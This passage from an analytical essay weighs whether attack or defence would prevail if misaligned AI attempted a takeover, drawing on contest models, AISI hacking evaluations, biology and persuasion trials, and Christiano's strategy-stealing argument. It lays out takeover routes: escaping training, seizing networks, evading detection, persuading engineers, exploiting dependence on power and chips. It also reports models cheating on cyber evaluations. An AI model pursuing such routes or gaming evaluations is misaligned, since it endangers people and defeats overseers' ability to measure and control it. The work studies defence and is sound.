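Missile defence probably fails the second. Suppose that an attacker fires A missiles at a warship and the ship fires D interceptors, spread evenly. Each interceptor destroys its target with chance P, and each surviving missile hits with chance Q. The expected number of hits is

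E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and a missile that gets through has a 50% chance of hitting the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. The number of hits keeps growing in proportion as both sides add missiles. The ship could prevent this only by launching so many interceptors that no missile got past, but interceptors get in each other's way and may hit friendly craft. Defence against drone swarms might turn out differently, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders would eventually gain from larger swarms.

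Software may fail the first condition, because finding a flaw does not fix it. A company can know about a flaw for months before every customer installs the repair. Suppose that in the ten-flaw example the defender fails to repair one in ten of the flaws it finds before the attacker uses them. The attacker's chance still peaks when both sides are moderately strong, but at high effort it levels off at 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, instead of falling towards zero. Using AI to find flaws faster does not lower this figure unless people also install repairs faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that automation would decisively favour defence if defenders could find large majorities of the flaws in their systems and do so faster than new ones appear. That is hard to do when AI also writes large amounts of new software.

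The attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of flaws. At x = 5, it is 6% with ten flaws but more than 99% with a thousand. With a thousand flaws, both sides need to reach an effort of about 9.6 to bring the chance back down to 6%. The more software people depend on, the more effort both sides must reach before the attacker's chance becomes low.

The model also treats a conflict as a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that further rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. An attacker who gets into a network in the first round might use that access to weaken the defences in the second, so the defender could lose before its larger investment has any effect.

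The effects of both sides growing stronger matter more for AI than for earlier technology. New technology can create a new kind of conflict or change how an existing kind works, but it can also simply let both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think people have neglected this last effect, partly because they discussed the balance between attack and defence mostly for ground invasions, and new technology does not enlarge an army as directly as it increases the number of software flaws someone can find. Adding another copy of a program also costs little, and becomes cheaper as the price of computing power falls. Within years, AI could take both sides through the stage where further growth favours attack, and perhaps into the stage where it favours defence.

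### A general formula

For a takeover attempt, which could involve hacking, persuasion and weapons all at once, no one can write down a model as specific as the ones for borders and software flaws. A more general contest success function will do for illustrations:

p/(1 − p) = λ × (s/(1 − s))^k

In this formula, p is the chance that an attempt by misaligned systems succeeds, and p/(1 − p) is that chance written as odds, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The misaligned systems' share of AI power is s, and the other side's share is 1 − s. The formula turns the ratio of the two sides' strengths into odds of success. It treats all misaligned systems as one side, and it is a version of a function that economists often use for contests such as lobbying and war.

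The symbol λ (lambda) stands for the attacker's advantage. When both sides are equally strong, the ratio of their strengths is 1, so the attacker's odds of winning equal λ. Its chance of winning is then 50% if λ is 1, 75% if λ is 3, and 25% if λ is 1/3.

The exponent k determines how much relative strength affects the outcome. Doubling the attacker's strength relative to the defender's multiplies its odds of winning by 2^k, which is 2 if k is 1 and 8 if k is 3. If k were very large, the outcome would be almost certain unless the sides were closely matched. Strength would hardly matter if k were near zero, and the outcome would depend on luck or λ.

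The old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength could mean that a threefold advantage gives an even chance. In that case, the formula fits the rule with either λ = 1/3 and k = 1 or λ = 1/9 and k = 2, but these versions give different results at other ratios. At 6:1, the attacker's chance is 67% in the first and 80% in the second. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to know both the break-even ratio and how much additional strength helps.

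The formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' strengths, so doubling both changes nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same fault in Lynn-Jones's definition. To account for scaling, λ has to change as AI grows more capable. In the software example the sides are always equal, so λ equals the attacker's odds. It starts at about 1.5 when x is 0.1, rises to about 17 at x = 0.69, and falls to 0.6 at x = 3 and 0.07 at x = 5. The formula also treats doubling the attacker's strength the same as halving the defender's, although the two had very different effects in the software example. The formula is rough, and λ in particular combines many factors that nobody has measured.

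### When one breakthrough is enough

Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers, hoping that each will stop what gets through the one before. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, warn that this can fail. They propose a "single domain theorem": if attackers can beat defenders in just one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then the rest of the defence is worthless. The domain could be hacking, persuasion or biological weapons.

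This is hard to dispute logically, since it follows from the word "sufficient". Its practical implications depend on how the defences fit together. Suppose an attack has to pass five layers in a row, and each independently stops half of all attacks. Only about 3% of attacks get through. Now suppose there are five separate routes to a takeover, each guarded by one layer that independently stops 90% of attacks. An attacker who tries all five has a 41% chance that at least one works, even though each layer is much better than those in the first case.

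Real defences would combine the two. If each of five routes has three layers, and each layer lets through 20% of attacks, an attack on a single route succeeds 0.8% of the time, and an attacker who tries all five has about a 4% chance of success. Adding a sixth route with only one such layer raises that chance to 23%. Further work on the first five routes would barely help, so the defender should focus on the sixth, if it knows that route exists.

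These calculations assume that the layers fail independently. AI monitors produced by the same training as the system they watch may share its blind spots or its goals, in which case three layers could give little more protection than one. This would be a smaller-scale version of the correlated failure that Christiano describes.

The claim becomes weaker when one asks which domains are sufficient for a takeover. Barten and Martin give a hypothetical example in which an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. They present this as a short sequence, but defenders could interrupt any of its several steps. Afterwards the AI would still have to keep the weapon, find people who obey it, and stop others from cutting its power. Breaking into a network is often enough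 to steal money, but it is much less clear that it is enough to run a country against its people's will. A weapon that killed almost everyone would be a stronger case, because few people would be left to take back control.

Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance between attack and defence is uncertain. Their analysis is conceptual, with no empirical test, and Barten confirmed in the discussion that AI had helped to write parts of it. Seth Herd argued there that such defences might work against AI at about the human level but not against systems that can plan and invent at a superhuman level. He expected them to provide months to years of improved safety, which might still be crucial.

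### The limits on lawful defenders

A misaligned system can copy itself to any server it can hack, spend stolen money and blackmail people. A defensive AI that answers to a company or a government can't, because its owners have to obey the law and are liable for what it does. Barten and Martin ask what legal form such a defender could take, and each form has limits:

- A private AI security company could protect its clients' systems but would have few rights outside them.
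- An AI police force could act only after another system had broken the law, and only within its own country.
- An AI army could act abroad, but normally not against its own citizens, and other countries might treat what it did as an act of war.
- An AI security service could work in secret with more freedom, but discovery could cause the same escalation.
- An AI that took over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution allowed, but it isn't clear that people would accept one.

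Defenders can act against a dangerous system more easily if its owner consents. A company whose model has escaped would presumably welcome help. But some owners may not believe their system is a threat, or may want it to take over, and then perhaps only the police could intervene. If the system gained power through persuasion and honest business, the police might never have a reason to intervene.

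Obeying the law also has advantages. Lawful defenders can openly get money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities, and people have more reason to believe what they say. An attacker that has to conceal every purchase works more slowly. Governments can also change the rules, and would probably do so quickly in an open emergency. Legal limits therefore seem most harmful during a quiet build-up, when there is no obvious crime or emergency. In the general formula, preventing a defender from using all its strength raises λ.

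More permissive laws also carry a risk. A defensive AI with the right to enter any computer and disable other systems would have much of what it needs to take over, so people would have to be confident that it is mostly aligned before giving it those powers.

### Whether technology changes the balance at all

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok thinks history gives little support to fears of a large shift towards attack (*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, 2023). He points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberwar, and viruses and ransomware remain a limited nuisance. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per head vary widely from year to year but show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and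 2013, even though weapons advanced from swords to air strikes.

His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. If a technology makes attacking easier, everyone becomes both more dangerous and more exposed, so the balance of power may hardly change. He expects AI to change the world more in the way the industrial revolution did than by letting small groups destroy countries. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance*, he compares the fear of a severe imbalance to predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil production peaked.

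Readers of the first essay objected to its evidence. Ben Stewart wrote that deaths per head are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, because many other things affect them and because both sides change their plans when the technology changes. He also named technologies that clearly seemed to favour one side, such as castles before the arrival of cannons, and machine guns in the First World War. The objection is strong because wars can be short and kill few people when attacking is easy, while strong defences can lead to years of slaughter in trenches. Deaths per head could therefore stay flat even if the balance changed a lot.

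The writer Gwern raised a different problem, that the historical record leaves out weapons people could build but had no use for. He thinks bombs that would poison much of the Earth with radiation are technically feasible, but a sane government has no reason to make them, and fewer than about ten states have ever been able to consider it. Low death rates in the past may therefore reflect what attackers wanted rather than what they could do. Misaligned AI systems might have less reason to avoid such weapons, since they might not need a habitable planet.

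A separate published reply to Tabarrok accepts that people often treat the balance between attack and defence too loosely, but argues that its long-run stability is not reassuring, because an attacker needs an advantage only once, for long enough to win. A conquered people gets no comfort from its conqueror later losing that advantage. The reply also questions whether AI systems would have to defend themselves against their own weapons, as human attackers do. If a system poisoned the air, people would need sealed buildings to survive, while the system could keep operating, at least if it no longer depended on human workers.

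According to the reply, the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, even though the average war has not. One reader suggested a less worrying explanation, which is that wars used to be local and happen at different times, whereas the world wars drew in much of the planet at once. The trend may therefore reflect more connected conflicts rather than more powerful weapons, although failures also spread in a connected world.

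Tabarrok's evidence shifts the burden of proof. People have predicted before that some new technology would make defence hopeless, and they were mostly wrong about computers. But his explanation applies best to rivals who resemble each other, with territory and populations to protect, and less well to a contest between people and systems that can copy themselves. His evidence also doesn't rule out the temporary peak in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models. A takeover would require only a few dangerous years, which a flat average over six centuries could easily hide.

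### Why a middling attack advantage may be worst for states

The balance between attack and defence also affects how states treat each other. Bressler and colleagues argue that easier attack leaves states worse off only up to a point. In their model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, worst when the balance is in the middle, and somewhat better again when attack has a large advantage. The usual view is that states keep getting worse off as attack becomes easier, because they fear each other more and have more reason to strike first. The October 2024 version of the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

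Two identical states choose whether to attack. Each has resources worth 1 and spends a share a of them on arms. They divide some disputed issues worth v equally while there is peace. If they fight, the loser disappears, and the winner gets all of v and the loser's territory, which it values at g, pays a war cost c, and never needs arms again. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, says how much states care about the future. If p is the chance that a state wins by striking first, their condition for peace rearranges to

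δ(1 − a) + v/2 ≥ p × (v − c + δ(1 + g)).

For example, let a = 0.2, v = 0.4, g = 0.5, c = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 63%. If arms take up 40% of resources instead of 20%, the threshold falls to 51%, because peace leaves less for other uses and a decisive war becomes more attractive by comparison. If the losses from war are large enough, here with c = 0.9, attacking isn't worthwhile even when victory is certain. Nuclear weapons may have had this effect between states, but they might do less to deter a misaligned system that has no cities to lose.

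When defence is strong, a few arms are enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, states must spend more to deter each other, until deterrence fails and they fight. Wars at that point are large and long, because neither side has much of an advantage and extra arms make the most difference. If attack gets easier still, striking first matters more than having a larger army, so states spend less on arms and wars end sooner. Bressler and colleagues cite China's Warring States period (475 to 221 BC), which ended after better siege technology helped the state of Qin conquer the other states in nine years.

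They urge caution about this because strong defence remains the best case, joining together peacefully is better than conquest, and many wars that leaders expected to be short turned into years of attrition. AI adds another reason for caution. States do better under a strong attack advantage partly because one of them wins and the rivalry ends. If misaligned AI systems won, their victory would be the takeover, and the people who lost would not benefit from the savings on arms.

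The more relevant case is one in which AI gives attackers a moderate advantage. States that fear each other would then have reason to arm heavily, and much of what they buy would probably be AI. They would be giving military power to systems they cannot align, at a time when long wars are also more likely. Such wars are one of the shocks that could lower the takeover threshold, so misaligned systems could benefit from the attack advantage without using it themselves.

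## What measurements say about AI in attack and defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest that attackers gain first and defenders later as both sides grow stronger, but we need measurements to know which stage AI has reached. The best measurements by far are of hacking. There are a few good experiments in biology and persuasion, while the evidence on physical force is mostly argument. Overall, researchers have measured attack more carefully than defence.

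### Cyber attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with a foothold in the network and has to do everything else itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

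By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the older version. With so few attempts, the rise could easily be luck, but the newer version also finished a second simulated network that the older one had failed to finish. Neither network had anyone defending it, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore showed little more than that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it was inside.

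AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts need for them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the newer rate, the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate.

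Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is hard to say by how much. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the model could do with a higher limit. The results could also overstate hacking skill, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating may raise a model's score.

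AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

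AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets or human help could well improve them. But several features of the test made the attack easier. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had switched off some of the usual Windows protections, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. Most importantly, the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond. The results are therefore a floor for what the models can do in a weakly defended network, but little evidence of what they could do against an active security team.

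Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could, on their own, compromise some British companies' networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

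Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, though not in fully hardened ones. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was still weak at evading detection, scoring 52% compared with Sol's 51%.

Evasion matters a great deal for a takeover, because the need to stay hidden might limit a misaligned system more than money would. At $168 a run, attacking a thousand networks like Zero Energy would cost only $168,000. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each compromised network has a 1% chance of noticing the intruder in a given week, independently of the others. An attacker inside one network would probably go unnoticed for a year, but an attacker inside a thousand would almost certainly be noticed somewhere in the first week. One discovery would not end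 the campaign, but it would give people a chance to warn each other and start disconnecting machines.

Attacks outside the laboratory are already doing damage. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attackers recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, and Engadget describes days of disruption to online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. These incidents were serious, but they fell far short of people losing control of the government.

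### Cyber defence

The same skills help defenders, who can use the models to find flaws in their own software. In May 2026, AISI noted that defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in which its engineers used models to look for insecure settings in AISI's own cloud systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder.

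None of these results measure how much safer a typical organisation becomes when both it and its attackers use AI. A fair test would put an AI attacker and an AI defender in the same network with similar budgets, then increase both budgets and see which side gains. AISI has said it plans to add active defences to its simulations. Until such tests exist, comparing attack scores from one year to the next can make the balance look worse for defenders than it is, because the simulated defender never improves.

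Finding flaws faster also helps defenders only if repairs keep up. AI may greatly speed up writing and checking repairs, but installing them can still be held up. A hospital may have to find an hour when it can restart its systems, and the manufacturer of an old machine may have gone out of business.

This delay becomes more dangerous as attackers speed up, because publishing a repair also reveals where the flaw was. Suppose an organisation takes ten days to install repairs. If attackers need thirty days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, the organisation is safe from that flaw. If AI cuts that to one day, the organisation is exposed to each such flaw for nine days, even though it installs repairs as quickly as before. Haigh advises organisations to repair flaws "within hours, not days", and to take offline any exposed system that they can't scan, repair or monitor. He admits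 that none of this advice is new, and the NCSC's need to repeat it suggests that most organisations don't follow it.

Developers can also try to keep attackers away from the strongest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But if one attempt in twelve still works, a patient attacker may succeed by trying repeatedly, unless OpenAI notices and closes the account first.

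Restrictions also hinder defenders, Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, because models that refuse security work slow down the people responding to an attack while their adversaries use models without such limits. The piece appeared on the blog of Cisco Talos, a security company's research group, which has a stake in the subject. The argument is still plausible, since defenders trying to understand an attack often have to ask the same questions as the attacker.

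A more basic limit is that refusals only stop a well-behaved model from helping a malicious user. A misaligned model trying to take over would be acting on its own goals, so there would be no user request for it to refuse.

### How much lead time defenders have

The strongest models usually appear first as closed models, which people can only use through the developer. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run, later reach similar abilities. Once that happens, nobody can monitor every user or withdraw the model, and removing its safeguards is often easy. The delay between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare.

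Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking ability of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models. It reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as the best models released four months earlier, but on The Last Ones it only matched a model almost seven months older.

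If time horizons double every 4.7 months and open models lag by four to seven months, the closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, a real but not overwhelming advantage. The open models can also be much cheaper. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models looks larger on some tests than on others. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*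 (2026) also gives results for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could hijack the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. In September, before open models had caught up, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark.

The NCSC expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how quickly people install their defences. Suppose defenders have a lead of L months, and that half of the organisations still unprotected install the necessary repairs every m months. At the end of the lead, the share still unprotected is

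u = 2^(−L/m).

With a lead of five months, the unprotected share u is 3% if m is one month, 50% if m is five months, and 75% if m is a year. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, but they suggest that for slow organisations, effort is better spent on reducing m than on extending the lead. If m is a year, doubling the lead to ten months would lower u from 75% to 56%, while keeping the lead at five months and cutting m to three months would lower it to 31%.

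The time left for installing repairs can also be much shorter than the lead. If defenders need three of the five months to get access to a new model, find the flaws and write repairs, only two months remain for installing them. Even if m is one month, a quarter of organisations would still be unprotected when the lead ran out. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, but planned to offer it to all paying customers within days. Defenders could repair very little in that time, so they have to rely on the safeguards in the public version until open models catch up.

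All of this assumes that the defenders have the best models. That's reasonable when the threat is a criminal with an open-weight model. But if the first dangerously misaligned system is the most capable model in the world, the defenders may have to fight it with older models they trust more. In that case, the misaligned system has the advantage of four to seven months.

### Biology

AISI found that by the end of 2025 the best AI models had far surpassed the 38% that people with PhDs or similar experience score on its biology questions. It also warned that knowledge alone is far from sufficient to match the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory.

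In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, some had access to AI models and others had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

The result is reassuring, but not very precise. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better. Even if AI had nearly doubled the novices' success rate, the trial might well have missed it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since.

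It is also unclear how far the trial's results apply to a misaligned system, which wouldn't have to work through novices. It could hire experienced people who didn't know what they were contributing to, or use a highly automated laboratory. The trial does support the idea that hands-on work remains a bottleneck. A system that can't do this work itself has to find people or machines to do it, and any of them could fail or raise suspicion.

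Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of biological models by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that users could undo it with further training. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because nobody can control what users do with them after downloading them.

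Once an outbreak has started, defence depends on noticing it early. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak a month sooner could mean responding to 100 cases instead of about 18,000. AI can help to search for unusual signals in hospital records or genetic samples, if someone collects them. It can also speed up vaccine design, but in the Covid pandemic, trials and production took up most of the roughly eleven months between scientists publishing the virus's genome and Britain authorising the first vaccine. Masks, clean air and spare hospital beds depend even less on intelligence and more on what people bought in advance.

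A severe pandemic could still help misaligned systems indirectly, as one of the shocks that lower the takeover threshold. But it would also threaten the workers who keep power stations running, so a system that needs those workers would harm itself by starting one.

### Persuasion

AI can already persuade people better than some professionals can. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations.

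The donations make this stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because people can say they have changed their minds without giving up any money. But donating a little money is easy, and nobody loses their job over it. A takeover might require an engineer to hand over a password or a general to ignore an order. These people would have more at stake, more time to think, and colleagues who might talk them out of it. But a misaligned system could spend months working helpfully alongside them first, so it wouldn't have to rely on one conversation.

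How much this matters depends on how many people the system needs to convince. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 30% chance of persuading any given person. If three people must independently approve an action, it persuades all three only 2.7% of the time. If any one of twenty engineers can grant it access, it persuades at least one 99.9% of the time. Rules that require several people to agree can therefore protect an organisation even if nobody in it becomes harder to persuade, though they protect it less if those people all ask the same AI for advice.

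Protective measures have had less attention than persuasion itself. AISI's RealityTest benchmark checks in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. AISI also found that the way users phrase their input affects how much models flatter them, so people can protect themselves a little by changing how they ask. These measures are useful against chatbots that mislead people unintentionally. But a system trying to deceive people could lie about being an AI, and a voter who didn't suspect she was talking to one would not think to ask.

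### Physical force

There is no equivalent of Zero Energy for physical force, in which an AI system would try to seize and hold a city. Public debate is mainly about what AI could do for states. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a perfect missile defence possible, so that the enemy could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Submarines have a large sea to hide in, and a country that fears a better missile defence can build more decoys.

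AI systems don't need to defeat an army if people give them command of one. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, as a precedent. They think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Several nations have given assurances that they won't automate launch decisions, but it is less clear that all nuclear powers would keep to them. As in Christiano's story, people would give the systems power because they felt they had no better choice.

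For now, AI depends on people to keep running. It depends on them in several ways, which would limit a rebellious system on very different timescales.

Electricity is the most urgent need, because data centres use it constantly and their backup generators often hold only enough fuel for a day or two. If grid operators cut the supply and stopped fuel deliveries, most of the machines would soon be off. A system spread over many countries would be harder to stop this way, because the operators would all have to act and know which buildings to disconnect. Hospitals and water companies may also depend on those buildings by then.

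Repair matters over months or years. If 8% of AI chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about eight years. That failure rate is made up, but it illustrates why a lack of repair may not protect people soon enough. Pumps, cooling systems and power lines would probably cause problems well before the chips did, and fixing them takes people who can climb a pole or weld a pipe.

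New chips are the hardest to get without people. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that frontier AI uses. Both depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. A misaligned system that destroyed this network could keep the computers it had, but would have great difficulty building more. It therefore has a strong reason to wait, or to take control without much destruction.

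This dependence on people wouldn't necessarily stop an AI system from taking over, because the people who do the work don't have to agree with its goals or even know them. Most workers at a power station, for example, can't see what each customer does with the electricity. A system that could pay, mislead or threaten workers might keep its supplies for years. Better robots would make it less dependent, and companies have good commercial reasons to build them. Measuring how long a data centre and its power supply could run without human help would help show how much protection this dependence still provides. The test would be fairly cheap compared with training a frontier model.

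| Domain | Evidence for attack | Evidence for defence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts | Defenders report advances in finding flaws with frontier models; safeguards refuse most forbidden requests | No test of an AI attacker against an equally well-equipped AI defender, or of how fast repairs reach real machines |
| Biology | Models exceed experts on questions; in a trial of 153 novices, AI made no clear difference in the laboratory | Filtering training data works, but users may be able to undo it; early detection and stockpiles could limit outbreaks | No comparable trial with newer models or with skilled staff |
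| Persuasion | AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much as professional canvassers | Tests of whether AI admits to being AI; rules that require several people to approve an action | No evidence on people with power, high stakes and months of contact |
| Physical force | Mostly arguments about nuclear deterrence and automated command | AI still needs people for electricity, repair and new chips | No measurement of how long AI infrastructure could run without willing human help |

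## How the share of aligned systems affects the outcome

In the hacking tests so far, nobody inside the network resisted the attack. In a takeover attempt, other AI systems might resist, because banks, power companies and police forces would be using AI too. The outcome would then depend partly on s, the share of AI power held by misaligned systems.

### Counting power instead of systems

The share of systems that are aligned can be misleading, because it leaves out what each system controls. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI systems, of which 990 answer customers' questions and ten manage its servers. If only those ten are misaligned, 99% of the systems are aligned, but the ten can switch off all the others.

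How much a system could contribute to a conflict depends on at least three things. Its computing resources determine how many copies of it can run and how fast they think. Its access is the set of accounts, machines and money it can use. Its position is what depends on it. A system that approves software updates, or that trains and monitors other systems, matters far more than most systems that use the same amount of computing. These factors multiply more than they add, so a severe lack of one largely cancels strength in the others. For example, a brilliant model on a disconnected computer has almost no power until someone connects it.

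There is no agreed unit for measuring how much each AI system matters to the outcome. A rough test is how much the chance of a takeover would change if that system switched sides.

To side with people in a conflict, a mostly aligned system has to report attacks it notices, reject forged orders, and keep working in conditions unlike its training. Good everyday behaviour isn't enough, so an assistant that is polite and accurate but obeys anyone with the password doesn't count as mostly aligned.

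Many systems may belong to neither side. Suppose that misaligned systems hold 20% of AI power, mostly aligned systems hold 30%, and the remaining 50% belongs to passive systems that continue their usual work. In the general contest formula with λ = 1 and k = 1, the misaligned systems have a 40% chance of winning, because the contest is 20 against 30. If the passive systems joined the aligned side, the contest would be 20 against 80 and the chance would fall to 20%. If the misaligned systems instead captured half of the passive systems, the contest would be 45 against 30 and their chance would rise to 60%. These numbers, like the others in this section's examples, only illustrate the mechanism.

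### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano asked whether people who control 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the future if misaligned AI controlled the other 1%. He started from an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, nothing sets the AI apart, so each of the hundred parties should expect 1% of the influence.

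This works only if people can match whatever the AI does. Christiano assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computers. People need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

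The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts a player. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that method herself. They can't both win, so the second player has no such method. An aligned AI would likewise find its rival's strategy through its own, equally good planning, without having to watch the rival. If a misaligned system could get rich by trading shares, an aligned system could make the same kind of trades and pay the profits to its owners.

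The 99% is an average, however. If the struggle ends with one winner who takes everything, an expected 1% of the influence means a 1% chance of winning. In the general formula, this is the case where λ = 1 and k = 1, and the attacker's chance of success is s.

People might do better than that. Christiano thought a large majority could often stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying it. A higher k can represent this advantage. With k = 2, misaligned systems that hold 20% of the power have a 6% chance of success instead of 20%.

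They might also do worse if misaligned systems have strategies that people can't copy, which would raise λ. With k = 1, the attacker's chance reaches 50% when s = 1/(1 + λ). That is 50% of AI power if λ is 1, 25% if λ is 3, and 10% if λ is 9. Exceptions to the assumption therefore lower the share that misaligned systems need for a takeover.

### Where copying fails

Christiano listed eleven exceptions and considered AI alignment the most important. If smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building it would be an excellent plan for someone who wanted paperclips and a bad one for everybody else. People face at least part of this problem while alignment is unsolved. They might have mostly aligned systems only up to some level of ability, either by luck or because weaker systems are easier to check. Misaligned systems could then gain from building more capable systems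 that share their goals, while people couldn't safely do the same.

Other exceptions arise because humans can get sick and can be persuaded. A misaligned system could threaten to release a plague that doesn't affect machines, though machines are vulnerable too because they need chips and electricity. It could also persuade people to want different things. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, anyone who persuades the user can redirect the AI without hacking it. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but many would find that harder to accept than isolating to avoid a disease. Some goals may also be easier to promote than others. If a simple slogan persuades more people than a complicated set of values does, people who hold those values can't copy the campaign with equal success.

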